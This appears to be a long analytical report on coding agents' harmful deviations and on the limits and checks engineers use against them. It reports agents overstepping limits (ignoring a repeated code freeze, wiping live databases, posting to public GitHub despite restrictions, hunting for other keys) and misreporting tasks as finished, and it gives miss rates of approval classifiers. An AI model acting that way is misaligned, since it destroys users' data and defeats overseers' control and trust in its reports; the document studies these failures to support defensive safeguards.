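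This is the clearest case of an agent breaking an explicit instruction, though it might have lost track of the freeze or given the repair priority over it. In hindsight, the user's repetition of the rule looks like a warning sign, since people seldom repeat a rule 11 times to an agent that is following it. Most engineers would have expected the agent to obey after so many reminders. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the production database.

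The second case, from July 2026, looks like a plain error. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma makes this comparison in a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because Prisma rebuilt the structure from an out-of-date folder.

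Running this command counts as a deviation because nobody had authorised the agent to erase the site's data. Nothing in Antipov's account suggests that the developer had forbidden the command, and comparing two structures sounds harmless. A reasonable engineer would have expected an agent with full access to a live database to run a damaging command eventually, though probably not this one. A separate test database, or a connection that could only read the live one, would have prevented the loss. The developer restored part of the data from backups and other sources.

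The third case, from September 2026, also looks like a plain error. According to Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026), a developer gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on tools for analysing stock options, and it completed the first ten correctly. The last job was to rebuild a test environment that should have held copies of the real files. The environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folder-like links to other locations, and these led to the live files. While emptying the environment, the agent deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* also describes the agent treating the links as ordinary folders.

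Ten successes were weak evidence that the agent could be trusted with the eleventh job. Even if every job had been equally risky, ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence), and this job involved deleting thousands of files. An engineer who remembered the junctions could have predicted the danger. Software that restricted deletions to the test environment would have prevented the damage, as long as it checked where each link led. The deletion also damaged the Git repository on the same machine, and the developer had no remote copy.

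William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to update page numbers, and it accidentally deleted a year of lecture notes and a syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files were later recovered from Dropbox.

Stricter wording might have helped in the Replit case, although repeating the instruction 11 times hadn't. It would probably have done little to prevent the July and September errors, because those agents apparently didn't realise that the data was live.

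Several reports also involve wiping something and rebuilding it. The Replit agent recreated tables, Prisma rebuilt a structure from old files, and Claude Code was rebuilding a test environment. @IT reports that Amazon's agent Kiro, while working on a minor bug, chose to delete a production environment and start again, which caused a 13-hour outage in one Chinese region. Programmers routinely do this with disposable environments, so the practice is presumably common in training data. A few publicised cases can't establish a tendency, but it would be sensible to check which environment an agent is about to rebuild.

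### What developers have disclosed

Developers can see much more of a run than users can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which OpenAI had been using internally on a limited basis. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the contest's own instructions and submitted its results to a public GitHub repository, despite restrictions meant to block outside access.

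The model faced conflicting instructions and followed the wrong ones. OpenAI's instruction should have taken precedence, because the contest's instructions were just text the model encountered while working. The mistake was also hard to undo. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it.

Earlier models had given up on the public submission when the restrictions blocked them, whereas this one kept trying for an hour. Someone who had worked with those models would have expected the new one to stop too. But the earlier models had stayed off GitHub partly because they couldn't reach it, so their record was poor evidence that they would follow the Slack instruction if they were able to break it.

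OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught such behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training this ability helped the model stay aligned for longer. This supports the idea that agents sometimes break a rule because they have lost track of it. OpenAI's account is better informed than a user's post, but OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and didn't say how many runs went well.

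Agents have also hacked other companies' websites. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this has been much discussed recently.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

To turn incidents into a rate, one needs to know how many runs there were and what share of the failures became public. If the press reports k failures, engineers started N runs, and a share s of all failures gets reported, then

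failure rate = k / (s × N).

Suppose the press covers 10 destructive deletions in a year with 10 million runs. If every deletion made the news, the rate would be one per million runs. If only one in a thousand did, the rate would be one per thousand runs. For coding agents as a whole, neither the share of deletions that make the news nor the total number of runs is public. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but these can only be a sample, because they average fewer than two sessions per person over half a year.

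The missing totals also make it impossible to compare agents by counting disasters. Claude appears in most of the cases above, which may only mean that a lot of people use it. At the same failure rate, an agent with ten times as many runs will produce about ten times as many disasters.

Independent logs are also rare. The July and September database and file deletions became known through Reddit posts, and TechRadar notes that the developer's post about the September case is no longer there. SC Media UK cites TechRadar, which relies on that post, so several articles can rest on one person's account. Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that after the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season, a newspaper's sources blamed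 an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

Readers can check such claims when the logs are published. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues published logs from a two-week experiment in February 2026, in which twenty researchers tried to make agents with email accounts and command-line access misbehave. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret. After a person who wasn't its owner approved the idea, it reset its own email setup and lost access to its mail. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't, so a user who relied on the agent's report would have described the run wrongly. Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that such failures happen, not to estimate how often.

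Some incidents also get more publicity than others. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the same API command deletes data immediately and permanently. Nobody in the available part of the thread blames an agent. Crane's post got 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck, and Railway recovered his data within days. Publicity may have affected how hard Railway looked for a copy, though the two cases may also have differed technically. A later customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS recovery when asking Railway for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*.

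Quiet deviations are even less likely to become public. If an agent weakens a test, the program usually keeps running and nobody writes a post about it. Near misses also go unnoticed. In one incident that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, a model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first. News reports therefore exaggerate the share of deviations that end in disaster, and the total number of deviations could be much higher than the number reported.

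### What usage data adds

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes the uneventful work that news reports leave out. It examined Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API from late 2025 to early 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds before Claude Code finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October and January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

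People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Watching may work well when an agent goes off course slowly, but a person can't step in quickly enough to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

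Claude Code also stopped on its own. In 12% of those stops it requested missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. So it was reasonable to expect Crane's agent to ask about the credentials. But the figures cover only the times Claude Code stopped, so they don't show how often it ran into a credential problem and continued.

Of the API tool calls, 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, if irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 200 calls would have about an 80% chance (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰) of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share of runs that include one is likely lower. Many irreversible calls are harmless, such as sending an email the user asked for.

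Having a human involved may provide less protection than the 73% suggests. @IT reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so people aren't necessarily careless to approve them, but approving so many can make clicking "yes" a habit.

The data's biggest gap is that it doesn't show what users had authorised. A person deleting an old test database and an agent deleting the wrong one can send the same command. Anthropic used Claude to classify the API calls one at a time, without reconstructing the runs they belonged to. A classifier given only the Prisma command might well have labelled it a harmless comparison. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably tests. The API sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and both datasets cover only Anthropic's models.

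Some of these figures are out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a separate classifier checks each action, and the user approves far fewer actions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

The closest published figure to a deviation rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade sessions for harm. Deleting rows from a production database was an example of severity 7 out of 10. @IT reports that 6.3% of graded sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode included unrequested actions at that level or above. But Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data.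 If the software flagged one session in a thousand, for example, 6.3% of flagged sessions would be 63 in every million sessions, plus any harmful ones it missed. An engineer can't work out the rate for ordinary use without knowing how many sessions the software flags and how many harmful ones it misses.

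## Limits on what an agent may do

Neither tests nor news reports tell an engineer how often an agent will do something harmful in ordinary work. The engineer still has to decide which files, servers and keys the agent gets. One common argument treats the uncertainty itself as a reason for firm limits:

1. Engineers know only roughly how often an agent will deviate, and can't tell in advance which run will go wrong.
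2. Some of the resulting losses are permanent.
3. An *enforced limit*, which software outside the model applies, works even if the engineer has predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.
4. Engineers should therefore put enforced limits on actions that could cause permanent losses.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the limits prevent more harm than they cause. Much of the disagreement is about how much harm they cause. These limits are ordinary engineering precautions against mistakes and overreach. Guarding against a model that deliberately worked against its operators would take much more.

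### Testing the premises

The evidence is strong that engineers don't know how often an agent will depart from its instructions. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. Even 1,000 runs without an overeager action are compatible with a rate of 0.3%.

The expected number of harmful actions depends on the average of the possible rates, and the high rates mostly determine that average. The true rate might also be lower than engineers fear, but that possibility reduces the average only so far. If an engineer thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a thousand, the average is about one in 2,000, which is half the higher rate and 500 times the lower one.

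An engineer who knew that an agent departed from its instructions exactly 1% of the time would have at least as good a reason to limit the agent as one who didn't know the rate. Uncertainty matters because engineers who don't know the rate can't assume that it is negligible.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where the outcome of recovery was known, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. Public reports over-represent disasters, so 40% is probably too high for mistakes in general. Whether a loss is permanent also depends on preparation. A deleted table is a nuisance if there is a backup from an hour ago, but it is gone if nobody kept a copy. Backups cannot undo leaks, such as a password being revealed to a stranger.

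The claim about enforced limits is true of only some limits. Guardrails failed in 147 of the 290 reports. Often the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the built-in reader could print it with `cat`. In other cases a filter checked commands for dangerous text, but blocking `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with Python.

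A harmful command may also look harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one of the paper's two example projects, the command deletes only the build files, and in the other, the source code and its history.

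An engineer who sets limits therefore still has to predict what damage is possible. If the agent's access key has no permission to delete databases, the agent can't use it to delete one, whatever command it tries and whether it misread the request, forgot a rule or took a shortcut. A list of forbidden commands is less reliable because the engineer may not think of every command that could delete a database.

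### Lowering the rate or capping the loss

The expected loss per month is

N × p × L,

where N is the number of actions, p the chance that an action is harmful, and L the average cost of a harmful action.

Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a month and one in 10,000 is harmful, for a total of five harmful actions a month. A better model then cuts the rate to one in 100,000, so the company delegates twenty times as many actions. The agents now take one million actions a month, and ten of them are harmful, twice as many as before.

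Delegation to agents can grow fast. In Willison's interview, Cat Wu said the internal version of the agent Claude Tag was producing 65% of the code changes from Anthropic's product engineering team.

The company can also reduce L. Suppose 99 in 100 harmful actions waste $200 of somebody's time, and the other one destroys data worth $500,000. The average cost is

0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,198,

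so five harmful actions a month cost about $26,000, nearly all of it from the rare disaster. Halving the rate would save $13,000. A backup that reduced the disaster to $5,000 of repair work would save almost $25,000, and the agent would behave exactly as before.

Averages also understate the risk to a small company, which a single $500,000 loss might close. With 60 harmful actions a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a loss that large, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

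The comparison would come out the other way if every harmful action cost about $200. There would be no very large loss to limit, so the company would do better to look for a more reliable agent or clearer instructions. Prevention is also the only thing that helps with leaks.

### Common measures

Here is how the usual measures would apply to the billing agent.

| Measure | For the billing agent | Problem it addresses | What it misses |
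|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Its key can read the staging database and do nothing else | Doing more than the user asked | Other keys on the same machine |
| Separate production access | It has no connection to the live database, and a deployment system applies approved changes | Mistaking live data for test data | Bad changes that a reviewer approves |
| Sandbox (an isolated environment) | It can write only to the project folder and reach only listed websites | Overreach outside the project | Damage inside the sandbox |
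| Dry run | A migration runs on a copy, and someone checks the result | Misunderstood requests, hidden side effects | Effects that leave the copy, such as emails |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted invoices stay recoverable for 30 days | Mistaken deletions | Leaks, and mistakes nobody notices in time |
| Independent backups | Copies sit on separate storage, under a key the agent lacks | Data loss from any cause | Leaks, and work since the last copy |
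| Confirmation | A person approves before the agent drops a table | Forgotten or conflicting instructions | Careless approval |

None of these limits would stop the agent from writing code that returns "30 February" for one invoice, because that shortcut uses only the permissions the agent needs for its job.

*Credentials* need more care than the table shows, because agents look for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other keys. In the experiments for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Sandeep Dhuri accidentally left four AI companies' keys in his agents' environment, and one run printed all four. Wu described one solution, a system in which outside software adds the key to each outgoing request, so the agent can use a service without ever holding the key.

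Engineers can also make permissions too narrow. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two classifiers that chose permissions for each task. One removed a needed permission in 21% of tasks, and the other did so in 11%.

Sandboxes would help with much of the reported damage, since 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong, Liao and colleagues examined involved harm outside the project. But sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as builds and test suites that need files outside it. Of the six harnesses the team compared, only two turned the sandbox on by default, and both could offer to rerun a failed command without it. Users who see that offer often enough may turn the sandbox off permanently.

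*Dry runs* replace a prediction about a command with an observation. The system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, Caper, does this for every shell command:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
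4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With Caper, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked only 1.0% of these safe versions.

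When the approving model had to predict the effects from the code, harm was even lower, at 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It could predict well enough to spot danger but couldn't reliably tell when code was safe. The test used one fairly small agent model and ran each task once, so the exact rates are uncertain. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it cuts off the network.

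*Delayed deletion* suits these accidents because users seem to notice most of them quickly. In reports that recorded when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately and 10% noticed later. Even a short delay would therefore have been long enough in most of these cases, though people who never notice a loss rarely report it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues extended the idea to all file changes with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents using it found and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

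Backups are the safeguard that depends least on predicting how the agent will behave, but they have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. Techzine notes that PocketOS had its backups on the same volume the agent deleted.

### Written prohibitions and enforced limits

The rule "Never edit the tests" in a rules file works only if the model reads it, keeps it in context and gives it priority over the request. Making the test files read-only for the agent's account protects them even if the model does none of this.

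In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the context, so a model that follows instructions more reliably wouldn't have helped.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested a 278-word rules file alongside a *gate*, a filter between the agent and a mock web service. Three agents faced temptations, such as a forbidden route that was available when the approved one had rejected their request. With the gate in place, they attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every such request. With no gate, and an irrelevant file of the same length instead of the rules, they took a forbidden action in 4 of 60 runs.

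The filter blocked the requests Dhuri had built it to block, as expected. The more useful result is that an agent with the rules file still made two attempts. Because of a scripting error, no agent was tested on the web service with the rules file but without the gate, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the file achieves on its own. The file may have some effect. In all five runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found in the repository, but it did so in none of the five runs with the file.

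The file also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. It contained a line about adding idempotency keys, labels that stop a system from processing the same request twice, and Codex added them even though the tasks didn't call for them. A read-only folder doesn't interfere with the task in this way.

Written rules are still worth having. If the system blocks the billing agent from editing a test, the rules file can include an instruction to report the faulty test instead of spending the next hour looking for a way around the block.

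### Do people read approval prompts?

A harness can require the user's approval before each risky action. In principle this is the most flexible limit, because a person can judge whether an action fits the request. But users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they do read some of what they are asked to approve, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

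Anthropic ran an experiment on this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative. Even so, the refusal rate would have to be much higher than 13.6% for human approval to be a dependable safeguard.

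In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review does little to predict whether a developer will check the agent's actions carefully.

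Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't show what caused the difference.

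Past approvals are a poor guide to what a user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A harness that learned from past approvals might therefore allow actions the user was too tired to review. They recommend that prompts make clear whether the user could reverse the action. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

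Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check most actions other than reading files and editing them inside the project. Those need no approval, since version control can reverse the edits. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't persuade it to allow an action. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check uses reasoning to review them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try a safer one. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

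In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. Because the overeager sample was so small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the measured rates, for the company with 50,000 actions a month, the classifier would block about 200 harmless actions, stop four of the five harmful ones, and miss one.

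In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but allowed the action because something looked like consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Like the agent, the classifier has difficulty working out what the user authorised.

The miss rate also depends heavily on which actions one tests:

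- In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands.
- On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, it missed 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.
- In an independent test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

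Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode on their tasks with hidden damage, and 62.7% ended in harm. They used a different classifier model from Anthropic's, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. But any approver that reads only the conversation will struggle to catch harm inside a tool.

By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Auto mode is probably better than having people approve actions inattentively, but it is weaker than an enforced limit, such as a key with narrow permissions, because it depends on a second model's judgement. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments.

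### Objections

The most common complaint about limits is that they slow work down, and some do. Approving each of 50,000 actions a month, at ten seconds each, would take a person 139 hours. But if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of API calls, confirming just those would take about an hour. Caper's sandbox adds about half a second to each command it allows, plus the few seconds the approving model takes. Backups and delayed deletion don't interrupt the agent, though somebody has to set them up and pay for the storage.

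Developers can limit the damage an agent does without dictating each step, which answers the objection that limits take away what makes agents useful. With a key that only reads the staging database, the billing agent can still choose how to look for the bug. *Why (Senior) Engineers Struggle to Build AI Agents* (2025) argues that experienced engineers trust agents too little and try to hard-code every step, when they should accept variation and manage the risk. On this view, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs may be good enough to use. That is reasonable for summarising emails but not for deleting customer records.

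The objection that limits encourage careless approval is correct about frequent prompts, and the good evidence for it is a reason to ask less often and show more. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. A prompt that reads "this will delete 22 tables from the live database" gives the user much more useful information than the command itself. It is not known whether people would still read such prompts after seeing a hundred of them.

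Engineers can't forbid an action they never imagined. This is a serious problem for lists of banned commands, less serious for a sandbox that blocks everything except what the engineers allowed, and least serious for backups, which work no matter what deleted the data. Some gaps will remain, such as links that lead out of the sandbox, as in the September file deletion.

Finally, better models may make some limits unnecessary. Wu recalled reading every permission prompt extremely carefully when Claude Code first came out, and often saying no, whereas almost everyone at Anthropic now uses auto mode. All five attempts behind Dhuri's gate came from one of the three agents. Limits that make up for a weak model, such as long lists of prohibitions, can reasonably be dropped when the model improves.

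Limits that cap a loss are harder to give up. The number of accidents falls only if the agent's error rate falls faster than the amount of delegated work grows, and a team would need a great many clean runs to confirm that the rate had fallen that far. Companies also keep backups and restrict access to production even when careful people do all the work.

### When lighter limits are reasonable

An agent needs few limits when its mistakes are easy to reverse and someone will notice them in time. The billing agent can run all night without asking for approval if it works on a disposable copy of the repository, with invented invoices, no keys and no network access. An agent also needs few limits if it is working on a prototype that nobody depends on, or if it can only read files that contain nothing secret.

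Version control justifies placing few limits on an agent's changes to source code, but only for work that someone has committed and copied elsewhere. The losses that Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied included changes that users hadn't yet committed. Committing work before the agent starts takes a few seconds.

A long run of good work is a weaker reason to relax an agent's limits than it may seem, especially if the next job is of a different kind. The limits should be tightened when the agent gains the power to do something irreversible. The billing agent might gain that power when someone gives it the production password to look up a single invoice. A temporary key that can only read the invoice table would work just as well.

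## Checks on the software that agents write

An enforced limit restricts what an agent does during its run, but the code it writes runs later with the program's own permissions. The billing agent's key can read only the staging database, but the program it edits can read every customer's invoices. A deviation in that code can go unnoticed for months before it does any harm.

Suppose the program loads every invoice through one function:

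```
def load_invoice(invoice_id, user):
    invoice = db.get(invoice_id)
    if invoice.customer_id != user.customer_id:
        raise NotFound()
    return invoice
```

The two lines starting with `if` are an access check. Without them, customers could read other people's invoices by changing the number in the web address. The job that emails monthly statements crashes because no user is logged in when it calls this function. An engineer asks the agent to fix the job, and the agent deletes the access check. The job now works, and the tests all pass because each one logs in as the customer who owns the invoice. Nobody authorised the agent to open the invoices to everyone, so this is a deviation, though the agent may have thought the check was a bug.

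### How often agent-written code is insecure

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave such holes. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities at three scales (a function, whole files, or a large part of the repository), which gave 450 tasks. Agents rewrote the missing code from a specification that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

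The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% (Kimi K3) to 25.1% (Claude Fable 5). GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks and was also secure on 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions were insecure.

The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for flaws that reveal private information. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that good programmers routinely include safeguards such as bounds checks, whereas nothing in the code shows who should be allowed to see a piece of data.

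The three-quarters figure doesn't apply to agent-written code in general, because the researchers chose places where developers had already made a security mistake, and favoured the harder ones. The developers' original code would score zero on the same tests. Security experts audited 20 failures per model and found that Fable 5 and Sol often seemed to reproduce the public project's code from memory, including the flaw.

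Asking agents to write secure code can help. One added sentence telling them to avoid plausible vulnerabilities raised Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, with little effect on whether the code worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%. The reminder did little to help any of the four models tested avoid flaws that reveal private information.

Other benchmarks give similar results. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that the agent OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, passed the functional tests on 93% of 186 Python tasks and the security tests on 28%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure on 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks.

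None of these benchmarks tested people on the same tasks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' code with people's, using 37,623 pull requests (proposed code changes) from public repositories. Within 90 days, developers reverted (undid) 6.1% of the merged changes by OpenAI Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. A search for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of people's.

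That is fairly good evidence that agents' code wasn't generally worse than human code on those measures. But the agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, and people may have given them easier work. Kraishan also looked for patterns only in added lines, so the search would have missed a deleted access check.

### The checks in order

A *compiler* rejects malformed code, and type checking rejects code that, say, passes a date where a function expects an amount. Neither would catch the agent's change, because a function without an access check is valid code. But a team can write the code that displays an invoice so that it accepts only a `CheckedInvoice`, which only the access check can create. The program then won't compile without the check. The agent could get around this by changing the type, but a reviewer would be more likely to notice that than two missing lines.

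*Tests that the agent can't alter* prevent it from weakening a test to pass it, but ImpossibleBench showed that an agent can still write code to suit a particular test. These tests also catch only the faults they check for, and nobody had written one for the billing program in which one customer asks for another's invoice.

*Tests written independently* are more likely to include that case if their writer works from the specification and hasn't seen the agent's code. An agent's own tests tend to miss the same cases as its code. In one of the benchmark's tasks, Kimi K3 wrote a class that imports files from an archive. It ran 33 of its own checks on the class, fixed a bug they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests, because the parser it had chosen lets an uploaded file create objects of almost any kind inside the program.

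The tests can also be wrong. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed 1.4% of the results from one benchmark, whose tests were purpose-written, and 32.4% of the results from another, whose tests were inherited. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that some inherited security tests only searched the source code for certain text, so an agent could pass by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests and accepted each security test only if it failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the fixed code. The billing team could do something similar by deleting the access check and seeing whether any test fails.

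Software can also generate attacks. FALCON, the system described in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, attacks the functions an agent has changed and reports any successful attack to the agent, for up to five rounds of repair. It improved security in every reported configuration, and most of the code that worked before still worked afterward. It might well use one customer's login to request another customer's invoice, but it would need some way to determine that the request should fail.

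*Static analysis* examines code without running it, usually by looking for known dangerous patterns. It is good at finding passwords in code and unsafe database queries. No general pattern reveals that a function lacks a necessary check on who is calling it, so the team would need a custom rule, such as one that flags any code that reads an invoice without an access check. Such rules can also raise many false alarms. An early version of one of Kraishan's patterns flagged ordinary import lines as a security flaw, which inflated the count about 150-fold.

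*Limits on the size of a change* make review easier, though they don't find any flaws themselves. Two deleted lines are easier to notice in a change of 20 lines than in one of 495, the median for Claude Code in Kraishan's sample (the human median was 52). Size limits probably don't make the agent's code more secure, since agents in Wu, Ge and colleagues' benchmark did at least as well on security when they rebuilt a large part of a repository as when they filled in one function.

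*Human review* gives someone a chance to ask why the deleted lines were there. A reviewer who knows the billing system would probably spot the problem, but a reviewer would miss it if they approved the change after just reading the agent's summary ("fixed crash in statement job") and seeing that the tests pass.

*Staged release* means giving the new version to a small share of customers first, watching for trouble, and rolling back to the old version if there is any. It catches crashes and slowdowns that appear only under real use. It would miss the deleted access check, because requests the program used to refuse would now succeed, so it would produce fewer errors than before. Once somebody noticed, a rollback could restore the check in minutes, but strangers might already have read some invoices.

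For this change, the independent test is the most reliable of the usual checks. A database rule that prevented customers from reading each other's rows would be even better, because it would protect the invoices however the agent changed the function. The statement job would then need its own narrow permission.

### More changes than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from the company. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. After comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers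 attribute a smaller increase, a factor of about 1.46, to AI use. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its baseline while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

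These percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly ninefold. People also commented on more pull requests than before (about 65, up from 39), but the total grew faster.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because changes that visibly broke the product would probably have led to more reverts. It doesn't show that quality stayed the same. A flaw leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the whole change instead of patching it:

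revert rate = share of changes with a flaw × share of those that someone notices and reverts.

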